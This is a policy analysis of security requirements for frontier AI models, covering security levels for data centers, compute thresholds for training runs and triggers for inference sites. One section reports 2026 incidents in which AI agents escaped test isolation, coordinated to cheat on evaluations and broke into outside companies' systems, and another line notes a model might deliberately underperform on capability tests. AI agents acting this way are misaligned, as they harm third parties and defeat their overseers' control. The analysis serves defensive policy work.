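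RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues more optimistically that companies can build SL5 sites today with proven technologies. The design is only for running finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step RAND calls for is detailed design and prototypes, so the claim rests on engineering analysis, not a working site. Training is harder to do in such a facility because researchers keep changing the code. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that their limits on outgoing data might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

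The US government has not yet published a threat model for the whole facility. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computing systems but leaves the site perimeter, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a related project.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped an environment that should have isolated them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test problems. They were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work. Of the problems they discussed,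 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved.

OpenAI blames the breach on several failures. Training had reinforced some kinds of cheating. The tests ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products and without the software that monitors a model's written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff had also seen agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

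A site with no outside connections, as the SL5 draft requires, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a site certified to a lower level probably would not have. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment the agents ran in, but they got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that had its own internet connection. Guards, locks and staff vetting would have made no difference. Even at a disconnected site, the agents could still have attacked the machines around them, and they did gain full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

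OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to the broadcaster PBS, and the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

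The main fault in Anthropic's cyber tests was configuration. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a "configuration error" had given the models access to the internet. The test required them to break into another machine to find a secret in a fictional scenario, but they should never have been able to reach real machines. More cautious models might still have stopped when they met real systems.

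Certifying Anthropic's own data centers would probably not have prevented the breaches, because the models reached the internet from a third party's test environment. That environment had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, which protected Anthropic but not the three organisations whose systems were breached. If certification had covered the test environment too, an assessor might have caught the error, though an annual inspection could easily miss a setting that someone changed a week later. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review, so the records were evidently good enough to reveal them, and regular checks might have found the first breach in April.

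OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, this time during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent got around a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The incident resulted from both the agent's behaviour and a flawed restriction, and a certified facility would have prevented it only if its standard required physical disconnection instead of filtering. OpenAI had announced stronger network isolation in late August in response to the July breach, but it was still extending the new controls, which may not yet have covered this run.

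### What facility security misses

Critics of a facility requirement can point out that a rival has other ways to obtain a model's abilities. One is distillation, in which a company collects a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. RAND includes this among its 38 routes. The attacker can be a paying customer, whom the facility is supposed to serve. The experts RAND consulted were very uncertain how well such attacks work now or will work in the future.

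Research ideas are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Rivals can use ideas that are lawfully released, and can pick up some others from a conversation at a party or a glance at a screen. The 20 experts in the study considered human sources the most serious threat. Researchers also work in offices, at home and at conferences, outside a data center's security.

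RAND's own findings support part of this criticism. Strong defences on one route of attack do not make up for weak defences on another, so a determined attacker may switch routes.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen training method, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, or a buyer who has them. Distillation also requires a training run, and the resulting model may not match the original. Facility security therefore matters most against criminals, terrorists and smaller states that could run a dangerous model but could not build one.

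The reply is weaker when the thief is a major power with large clusters and good laboratories. Such a state could use stolen ideas in every later model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some ideas more valuable strategically than any single set of weights. Protecting weights would still deny it a finished model and delay it somewhat. The case for the requirement is therefore stronger if a legislator's main aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from people who could not develop them than if it is to preserve a national lead.

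### Matching the attacker to the model

RAND does not specify which models need which security level. A drafter has to decide who would want a model badly enough to mount each class of operation, and how much harm would follow if they succeeded.

SL3 is a sensible minimum for every covered model, because criminal groups and disgruntled employees might steal something worth hundreds of millions of dollars even without a geopolitical motive. SL4 is appropriate when a stolen copy would substantially help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, because the kind of operation that intelligence agencies routinely carry out could then cause a catastrophe.

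The case for SL5 is strongest for a model that can do most of the work of AI research. Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft mainly for a laboratory approaching that point, since states would then have an exceptional incentive to steal the model or sabotage its training. They also expect a growing share of such a model's value to come from research inside the company, so disconnecting it would sacrifice less of its value than disconnecting a chatbot with millions of customers. Their draft lets each organisation designate which of its models need SL5. A law should not copy that provision, because a developer in a close race has a reason to postpone the designation.

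Setting the level too high too early would amount to a ban, because no company could train a covered model until someone had built and certified an SL5 site. Waiting until a model has shown dangerous abilities is also risky, because its weights would already be in a building designed to withstand only weaker attackers. The rule could assign a level before training, based on the abilities the developer and the regulator expect, and require new sites to include the features owners cannot add later.

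Agents need a separate condition, because how badly someone wants to steal a model does not determine how much damage it could do to other people's computers. A model at SL3 might already be able to break into them. Developers should have to test such a model with no physical route to the internet, even when a contractor runs the test.

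## Setting the threshold for training runs

A model can't be tested before it is trained, so lawmakers have relied on the amount of computing involved. They can set the threshold by the total number of operations used to train a model or by the speed of the cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, a cluster's speed rating is the car's top speed.

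### Total operations and cluster speed

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report plans for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The first threshold applies to a model, and only its developer knows in advance how large the training run will be. The second applies to equipment, so the owner can tell at installation whether a cluster exceeds it. Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a threshold based on speed applies to the mere possession of hardware, which the owner might use for deployment as well as training.

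The duty to use a certified facility should depend on the total compute used to train a model, because the requirement exists to protect model weights. A huge cluster that trains hundreds of small models may hold no weights that an intelligence agency would want to steal. The cluster's computing speed is more useful for an early duty to register, because the regulator can use it to identify sites that might need a certificate.

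| Measure | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ operations, for exports of weights | Never enforced, now repealed |

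A model above the European figure is only presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Its developer may try to show that it does not.

In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, while outside estimates put GPT-4 and a few others above 10²⁵. The US threshold of 10²⁶ was therefore meant for future models, and the EU threshold of 10²⁵ for the best existing ones. Training compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 16 times as much compute as those of mid-2024, and a threshold of 10²⁶ no longer covers only unprecedented models.

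In an outside study for the European Commission, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. They thought 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. An inspectorate could not plan its staffing around a range that wide. A facility requirement would involve fewer inspections than there are models, though, because one site can train many.

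### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A cluster of 10,000 chips would need ten times as long.

| Line | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 289 days |

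The time the larger cluster needs to reach 10²⁶ operations depends on its utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, which would mean 58 days at the low end and 19 days at the high end.

The larger cluster has a peak speed of exactly 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the American reporting threshold. The smaller one has a tenth of that speed but could still pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. Most leading runs last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues consider it unlikely that any will exceed a year. About 8,000 of these chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a reporting threshold that covers every cluster capable of such a run would be about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, one-twelfth of the figure in the American order.

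The order set a much lower threshold for biological models, at 10²³ operations. A hundred chips would pass that in 29 days, so a facility requirement at that level could apply to ordinary university laboratories. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological models, because researchers have not established that more compute reliably makes them more capable. If such models need protection, a drafter would do better to define them by what they can do.

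The number format affects how long a training run takes, but not how many operations it needs. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. The 10¹⁵ figure assumes 16 bits. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 14 days, and a cluster of only 50,000 would reach the speed line. A speed line therefore has to specify a format, or two owners of identical clusters could report different figures.

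Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally toward the total, because models trained with the same number of 32-bit or 16-bit operations differ only slightly in ability. That may not hold for extreme formats such as BitNet, a design with one-bit weights. They calculate that BitNet could cut the usual six operations per weight per token to about 0.16, but they get this figure by dividing by the energy saved, which is a poor guide to the number of operations avoided. The European Act counts floating-point operations, so a developer could argue that training with integer arithmetic does not count. Heim and Koessler recommend the broader word "operations", and the American order explicitly covered both integer and floating-point operations.

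### What counts towards the total

After pre-training, the first long training run, developers fine-tune a model and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights according to how well it did. There is no agreed standard for adding up the computation used across these stages. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of that model.

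Those tests suit a law that ranks finished models by capability. A rule against theft needs some different answers.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | Better rule for a facility requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, including the model's own attempts | Same |
| Making reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Same |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Add to the original total | Same, with an exception for published weights |
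| Discarded runs | Leave out | Treat each as a model in its own right |
| Combining separately trained models | Depends on the method | Add the totals |

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. They argue that research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more compute and at most about 14% for the general models they knew of, and that measuring every later adjustment would be a heavy burden. The argument that fine-tuning adds little compute has weakened since 2024. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training. Ignoring compute used after pre-training would give developers a reason to shift more of their work there.

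In reinforcement learning, generating attempts can also take far more compute than updating the weights. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The attempts can run on different machines from the updates, but each of those machines needs a copy of the weights, so they belong in a certified facility too.

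Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces for training another. Recital 111 of the EU Act lists generating it among the activities that count toward a model's training compute. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when other developers could reuse the data, partly because an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote a dataset or how many answers were rejected for each one kept. Excluding it would weaken a facility requirement only slightly, since any covered model that writes the data must already run in a certified facility. But a small model trained on a large model's answers may be more capable than its own compute total implies.

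Counting fine-tuning compute together with the compute already used to train the model prevents developers from avoiding the rule by splitting training into stages. If a developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model that has already used 9 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds 10²⁶ and the model needs protection. A model that is already above the threshold stays above it after any fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the rule by changing the weights slightly. Published weights need an exception, because otherwise a student who fine-tuned a downloaded model on a laptop could need a certified facility. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, provides a possible limit for this exception. It would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

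Erben and colleagues exclude discarded runs because they do not contribute to the model that customers use. But a model rejected in favour of a slightly better one would still be worth stealing. If an abandoned run passed the threshold, its weights should stay in a certified facility until the developer deletes them. Small failed experiments should not be added together, since none of them produces a model near the threshold.

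Developers could also avoid the threshold by combining models. They could train ten models with 10²⁵ operations each and make them parts of a single larger one. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest part's compute, 10²⁵ operations, though they concede that a developer could hide compute this way. For a model made by averaging the weights of separately trained versions, they would add up the compute unique to each version. Adding up the compute in both cases, and counting any shared starting model once, is simpler and safer.

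The law must also specify how precise compute estimates need to be. Across 23 models, estimates based on hardware differed from those based on the number of weights and tokens by an average factor of 1.4. Erben and colleagues would average the two, but their main text uses a geometric mean and their annex a harmonic one, which could put a borderline run on different sides of the threshold. They would also excuse developers from tracking minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute. If a developer left that 20% out, a nominal threshold of 10²⁶ would in effect be 1.25 × 10²⁶. A ban needs one official method, and the hardware count is probably the better choice because the compute provider can produce it too. Checking a declared total is a separate problem.

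### When the certificate must be in place

Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. Erben and colleagues set out what a developer typically knows at each stage:

| Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| 3–12 months | Available compute and approximate model size |
| 1–3 months | Design and amount of data |
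| 2–6 weeks | Results of small-scale trials |
| Up to 2 weeks | Final settings and committed hardware |

They favour notification at the last of these stages, when the estimate is reliable and the main spending has not begun. Two weeks is enough time to notify a regulator, but it is unlikely to be enough to inspect a data center, and certainly not to rebuild one. A developer planning a run near the threshold would therefore have to choose a certified site when it first reserved the hardware, while its estimates were still rough.

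The certificate should be in place before the start of any run whose planned total exceeds the threshold. Requiring it only once the run crosses the threshold would be too late. After 28 days, the 100,000-chip cluster has done about 97% of the 10²⁶ operations, and a checkpoint stolen that day would be worth nearly as much as one stolen two days later.

Some developers will cross the threshold without planning to, because they extend a promising run or keep updating an old model for years. The simplest rule is that they must stop below the threshold and may continue only in a certified facility. An alert at half the threshold would help with slow runs, since 10,000 chips would take another 145 days to reach 10²⁶. The larger cluster would take only two weeks, so its operator would need to have planned for certification from the start or be ready to leave very expensive chips idle.

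### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as a first filter. A regulator can measure it cheaply and estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without learning a developer's secrets. A developer cannot easily cut compute without making a worse model. Compute also rises with cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. At the $1.80 an hour they assume for renting an H100, the 100,000-chip run would cost about $125 million. Their own estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations implies that the chips run at about 70% of peak speed, well above the usual range.

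Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean greater capability, and greater capability can mean greater risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Capabilities can also appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 had almost no success at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. The jumps may still matter to a regulator, because a cyberattack usually has to be fully correct to do harm.

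In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued against relying on these thresholds. She pointed out that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, and that nobody had given a clear scientific justification for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Data quality and better training methods can matter as much as scale. There is good evidence for her first point. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. But the test measured one narrow skill, and smaller models still seemed to lack the broad reasoning of larger ones.

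The most capable models may not be the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI apparently relied more on post-training for GPT-5. A threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have required a certified facility for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

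Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can designate a dangerous model below the threshold by other means. This is a reasonable answer for a law about testing and reporting, but a weak one for a facility requirement, because by the time officials designate the model, its weights have existed for months in an uncertified building. In response to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary, they suggest setting it to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That gives a regulator a manageable workload, but it does not show that models just below the threshold are safe to leave unguarded.

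Heim and Koessler also warn against using compute alone to decide which protective measures a developer must keep, unless the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. They accept precautionary security based on compute if developers can relax it after showing that a model is safe. They think stricter duties generally call for higher thresholds. A facility requirement is stricter than a duty to report, so a government that asks for reports at 10²⁵ would have good reason to demand certification only at 10²⁶ or above.

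### How algorithmic progress moves the line

As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

That is barely above the European threshold, and 10,000 chips could do it in 32 days. Erben and colleagues estimate that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of the $125 million run to about $8 million.

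The true rate is uncertain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving time of eight months, which implies 2.8 times a year, but the 95% confidence interval for the halving time is roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the compute needed after two years could range from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. These figures describe language models up to about 2023, and Erben and colleagues note that repeating the measurements at the scale of the largest models would be prohibitively expensive. Progress may also come in sudden breakthroughs, which an annual average would hide.

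Lowering the threshold at the same rate would keep it at a constant level of capability, but it would bring in more and smaller developers every year, along with many old models. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and they expect it mostly to rise so that it continues to identify the leading models. They consider tying it automatically to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of that run's total compute, but developers might then disclose or conceal their totals to move the threshold. Their summary recommends reviews twice a year, while the main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

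Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the requirement is for. If a government mainly wants to protect a national lead, it can raise the threshold as the largest models grow. If it wants to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists, a model that could help build a weapon in 2026 is no less dangerous in 2028 just because larger models exist. The best reason to stop guarding it would be that anyone could download an equally capable model, or that society had developed adequate defences. The Diffusion Rule's comparison with published models is useful here, although it measured equivalence in compute and so would have the same problem with algorithmic progress.

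Raising the threshold also creates a problem that reporting laws do not have, because the weights of models that fall between the old and new thresholds might become free to leave certified facilities. An increase should not release them automatically. If the threshold is lowered, developers would need time to move newly covered models into certified facilities.

### Capability, revenue and combined triggers

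Capability tests, such as the classified one under Executive Order 14409, measure something much closer to the danger, but their results come too late to decide where to train the model. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt might reveal it. Heim and Koessler add that a developer, or a deceptive model, could deliberately lower the score. The tests are better suited to deciding, after training, whether to raise or relax the model's security level.

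Regulators should be cautious about relaxing the threshold, because later improvements can make an existing model much more capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Developers should have to apply the best available techniques before the test, and regulators should leave a margin for better ones developed later.

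"Effective compute" is an attempt to combine the two approaches by adjusting the operation count for algorithmic progress. If a new method made training three times as efficient, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now, because researchers disagree about which performance measure to use and outsiders would need the developer's secrets to check the result.

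Company size is easier to check. California puts its heaviest duties on developers that pass 10²⁶ operations and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, while Anthropic's proposal would also accept heavy research spending as evidence of size. These figures indicate who can afford compliance, but they are a poor guide to whether a model is worth stealing. A new company could spend $125 million from investors on the 100,000-chip run before earning any revenue. A threshold based on the cost of the run would cover that company. However, lawmakers would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and would have to adjust the figure as computing became cheaper.

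How a rule combines its triggers matters as much as which triggers it includes. Requiring both high compute and high revenue would exempt new companies with little revenue, which may also have the weakest security. A facility requirement should apply to every planned run above the compute threshold, whatever the developer's size, and to any smaller model that later shows dangerous capabilities in a test. Because testing can reveal those capabilities only after training has begun, the regulator could also let developers seek certification voluntarily before smaller runs that they expect to produce unusually capable models.

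## Setting the threshold for deployment

A covered model may run at dozens of sites for years after its training ends. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, serving a popular model can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute than training it did. Inference sites also have to accept requests from the public, while a training cluster can operate with few outside connections.

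A thief needs only one copy of the model and can look for it at the worst-guarded site, so spending more on security at the other sites does little good. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a given year. With one site, the risk of a theft is 1%. With 30 sites whose risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

### Weights, cluster size or capability

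The training threshold determines which models the rule covers. Drafters must also decide what brings a particular inference site under it.

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The site holds the weights of a covered model | Small sites, backups, use inside the developer's company | Dangerous models trained below the threshold; copies the developer hides |
| The cluster exceeds a set inference capacity | Large sites, whatever they run | Small sites with a complete copy; copies in storage |
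| The site holds a model that showed dangerous abilities in a test | Dangerous models of any size | Untested models; abilities the testers failed to find |

Theft is the main danger, so the best main trigger for the duty is the presence of a copy of the model's weights. The AI Diffusion Rule used this trigger for exports. The trigger depends on good records, though, because a compute provider usually cannot tell from a workload which model is running. The developer would have to register every copy, and the provider would have to refuse any unregistered copy of a covered model. Heim and colleagues suggest similar tasks for providers, including checking that a deployed model has the necessary licence. But their definition of a compute provider leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, which is how many businesses now buy AI. Drafters who borrow the definition should add those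 services.

Encrypted copies need a separate clause, because developers have to move weights between sites and also keep backups. If the keys stay in a certified facility, an encrypted copy elsewhere is of little use to a thief, so the rule could exempt it.

A capability test works better for deployment than for training, because a developer can test a finished model before sending copies elsewhere. But it doesn't cover the weeks or months before the test, so it should supplement the weights trigger.

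### A complete copy on 15 chips

Take a model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and chips with 141 gigabytes of memory, the amount on Nvidia's H200:

2 × 10¹² weights × 1 byte = 2,000 gigabytes

2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2, so 15 chips

Together the 15 chips hold 2,115 gigabytes. That leaves 115 gigabytes for working memory, which stores intermediate results for each conversation in progress. The operator of a commercial service would want more, but two ordinary AI servers can hold 16 chips.

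If each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 15 chips reach 1.5 × 10¹⁶, less than a six-thousandth of the speed at which Executive Order 14110 required owners to report a cluster. A cluster-size threshold set that high would therefore miss a site that holds a complete copy of a covered model. Lowering the threshold to 15 chips would cover university laboratories and ordinary companies that have never held such a model, and would still miss a copy stored on a disk, which needs no AI chips.

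A thief would need only the same 15 chips. Renting them would cost $54 an hour at $3.60 per chip, twice the H100 rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024.

Capacity is still useful as a secondary trigger. Someone who takes over a very large inference cluster could run thousands of copies of a model at once without removing anything. Owners registering such clusters should therefore have to declare which covered models they host.

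### How companies serve leading models

Developers now sell their best models through several cloud companies at once. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was available on Anthropic's platform and from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the software vendor Zilliz. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Microsoft's customers first through a limited access programme. Amazon Web Services made it generally available on 8 September, according to its announcement, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

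Cloud companies group nearby data centers into regions. Customers can call a model from far more regions than are known to run it. The figures below come from three AWS technical pages for customers (*Claude Fable 5.1*, *Claude Opus 5* and *GPT-6 Astra*) and from Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.6.

| Model and cloud | Regions where customers can call it | What the company discloses about where it runs |
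|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, AWS | 33 commercial, 2 for government | Six regions for commercial requests kept within the US and Canada |
| Claude Opus 5, AWS | 33 | Four regions can handle a request entirely on their own |
| GPT-6 Astra, AWS | 17 | One region, Oregon, can handle a request entirely on its own |
| GPT-5.6, Microsoft | 28 | Global requests may go to any region that hosts the model |

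A customer in Cape Town can call Fable 5.1 through the local AWS region, but the request may run on another continent. The Cape Town entry point would need a certificate only if it also held the weights. AWS does not list the destinations for worldwide requests, so the number of regions holding the weights could be well above six. That number can also grow quickly. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, by the Japanese firm Classmethod, found Fable 5 active in five AWS regions on 1 July, up from two in an earlier check.

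The number of certificates depends mostly on how widely companies spread copies of their models. If three cloud partners each kept a model in five regions, with two buildings per region, 30 buildings would need certificates. If each partner used 30 regions, 180 would. The totals for different models would overlap heavily, since one certified building can hold many models, and AWS's Virginia region can already handle requests for both Claude models in the table. An inspectorate could plausibly handle a few dozen sites in its first years, but probably not several hundred, so the rule would push companies to keep their copies in fewer buildings.

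They already have the means to do so. Microsoft's global service may process a request in any region where the company has deployed the model, so customers who choose it have already accepted distant processing. AWS charges 10% more to keep an Astra request within one region or within the US and Canada ($55 per million output tokens instead of $50). The cost to AWS may differ from that surcharge, but restricting where a model runs is evidently an ordinary commercial service.

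### Regional servers

Companies put servers near customers partly for speed. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between London and Virginia, roughly 6,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 60 milliseconds. That delay matters in a live voice conversation but hardly matters for a long written answer or an agent that works for an hour, so speed alone is a weak reason to exempt a regional site.

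Local law is a better reason for keeping a copy of a model in a particular country. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) describes a service for customers whose requests must be processed in India, using sites such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. Microsoft has opened a similar zone for Asia and the Pacific. Where such laws apply, companies would need to have a certified building in each country or group of countries, or offer a less capable model there. The Indian service launched with Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family, but not Sol, the most capable.

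### Use inside the developer's company

A developer's staff often use a model long before customers do. If the rule requires a certified facility wherever the model's weights are held, drafters do not have to decide when internal use counts as deployment, because the developer must already keep the model in such a facility from the training run onwards.

Employees could still work from an ordinary office by sending requests to the certified site. The office would need a certificate only if someone copied the weights to a machine there. Outside testers should normally work the same way, because each copy of the weights sent to a tester creates another place to guard.

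### Models in customers' own data centers

Some customers want to run the model on their own premises so that their data never leaves. Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer its Gemini models this way. Shirodkar (2025), the executive in charge, described a platform that scales from a single server to hundreds of racks. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that a version with no outside connection became generally available that August. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Cirrascale, a smaller compute provider, was also offering Gemini from its data centers.

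OpenAI has also put a model on a customer's machine. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. OpenAI describes the machine as a shared resource for researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories.

These sites differ widely in how well they could protect a model. Los Alamos already guards nuclear secrets, and the US government has approved Google's disconnected platform for Secret and Top Secret work, according to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*. An assessor could accept much of this as evidence. A factory's server room might have only one locked door. The rule should hold both to the same standard and forbid the developer from delivering the weights before the site is certified. Customers that cannot meet the standard could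 use the model remotely from a certified site or run a weaker one themselves.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* also refers to protecting weights in use with confidential virtual machines and remote attestation. In such systems, the processor encrypts the model's memory and signs a statement of which software is running. The system receives the decryption key only if that statement is correct. This should stop a curious administrator from copying the weights. It is less reliable against an owner with laboratory equipment and unlimited time alone with the machine, because researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors they physically possessed. Attestation should therefore reduce what an assessor requires of a customer's site, but it should not replace the certificate.

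### Compressed, distilled and fine-tuned versions

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. At four bits per weight, the two-terabyte model shrinks to one terabyte and fits on eight chips, usually a single server. It may lose a little accuracy, but it is still the same model. If a rule applied only above a minimum file size, developers could avoid it by compressing their models, which would not reduce the danger. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem for models produced abroad because its text in AGORA explicitly included quantized versions.

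A distilled model is harder to classify, because it has new weights and may have taken far less compute to train than the model whose answers it imitates. A rule covering every distilled model would be unworkable, because nobody could reliably trace the ones outsiders make. But exempting them all would let a developer move most of a dangerous model's abilities into a smaller one and run it anywhere. A reasonable compromise is to presume that a model distilled by the developer itself needs the same protection as the original until a test shows it lacks the dangerous abilities.

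The presumption would be costly if testing were slow, because companies sell small models for high-volume work. Microsoft's standard price per million output tokens is $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $30 for Sol, though it announced a temporary cut to $20 for Sol from 1 September 2026. Developers should be able to complete the tests before release and then host small models in ordinary data centers.

A fine-tuned copy of a covered model is still above the training threshold, so it has to stay in a certified facility too. However, one common fine-tuning method saves the changes in a small separate file, which a customer could keep anywhere because it does not work without the original weights.

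### A tiered scheme

The triggers work best together. A site falls under the rule because of the weights it holds, and tests determine how strong its security must be. Operators must register large inference clusters regardless of which models they run. The tiers below use the security levels suggested earlier for different models.

| Tier | Models | Where copies may go |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Above the training threshold and not yet tested | Only facilities the regulator approved before training |
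| High-risk | Any size, with dangerous abilities | Facilities at SL4, or SL5 if the model can do most AI research |
| Standard | Above the threshold, with no dangerous abilities found | Facilities at SL3, including customers' own |
| Exempt | Distilled models that passed the tests; models no more capable than one already published | Anywhere |

Moving a model into the exempt tier should require an official decision. There is a precedent in the Diffusion Rule, which let a developer ask BIS to confirm that its model fell below the standard set by published models.

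Anthropic already attaches conditions to particular models. AWS (2026) reports that the company designated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", a category with additional policies on data retention, safety review and access that apply on every platform offering the model. Customers must agree to let AWS review their use before they can call the model through AWS. The announced policies concern customers' data and behaviour, not the security of buildings, but they suggest that a designation can apply to a model whichever cloud company offers it.

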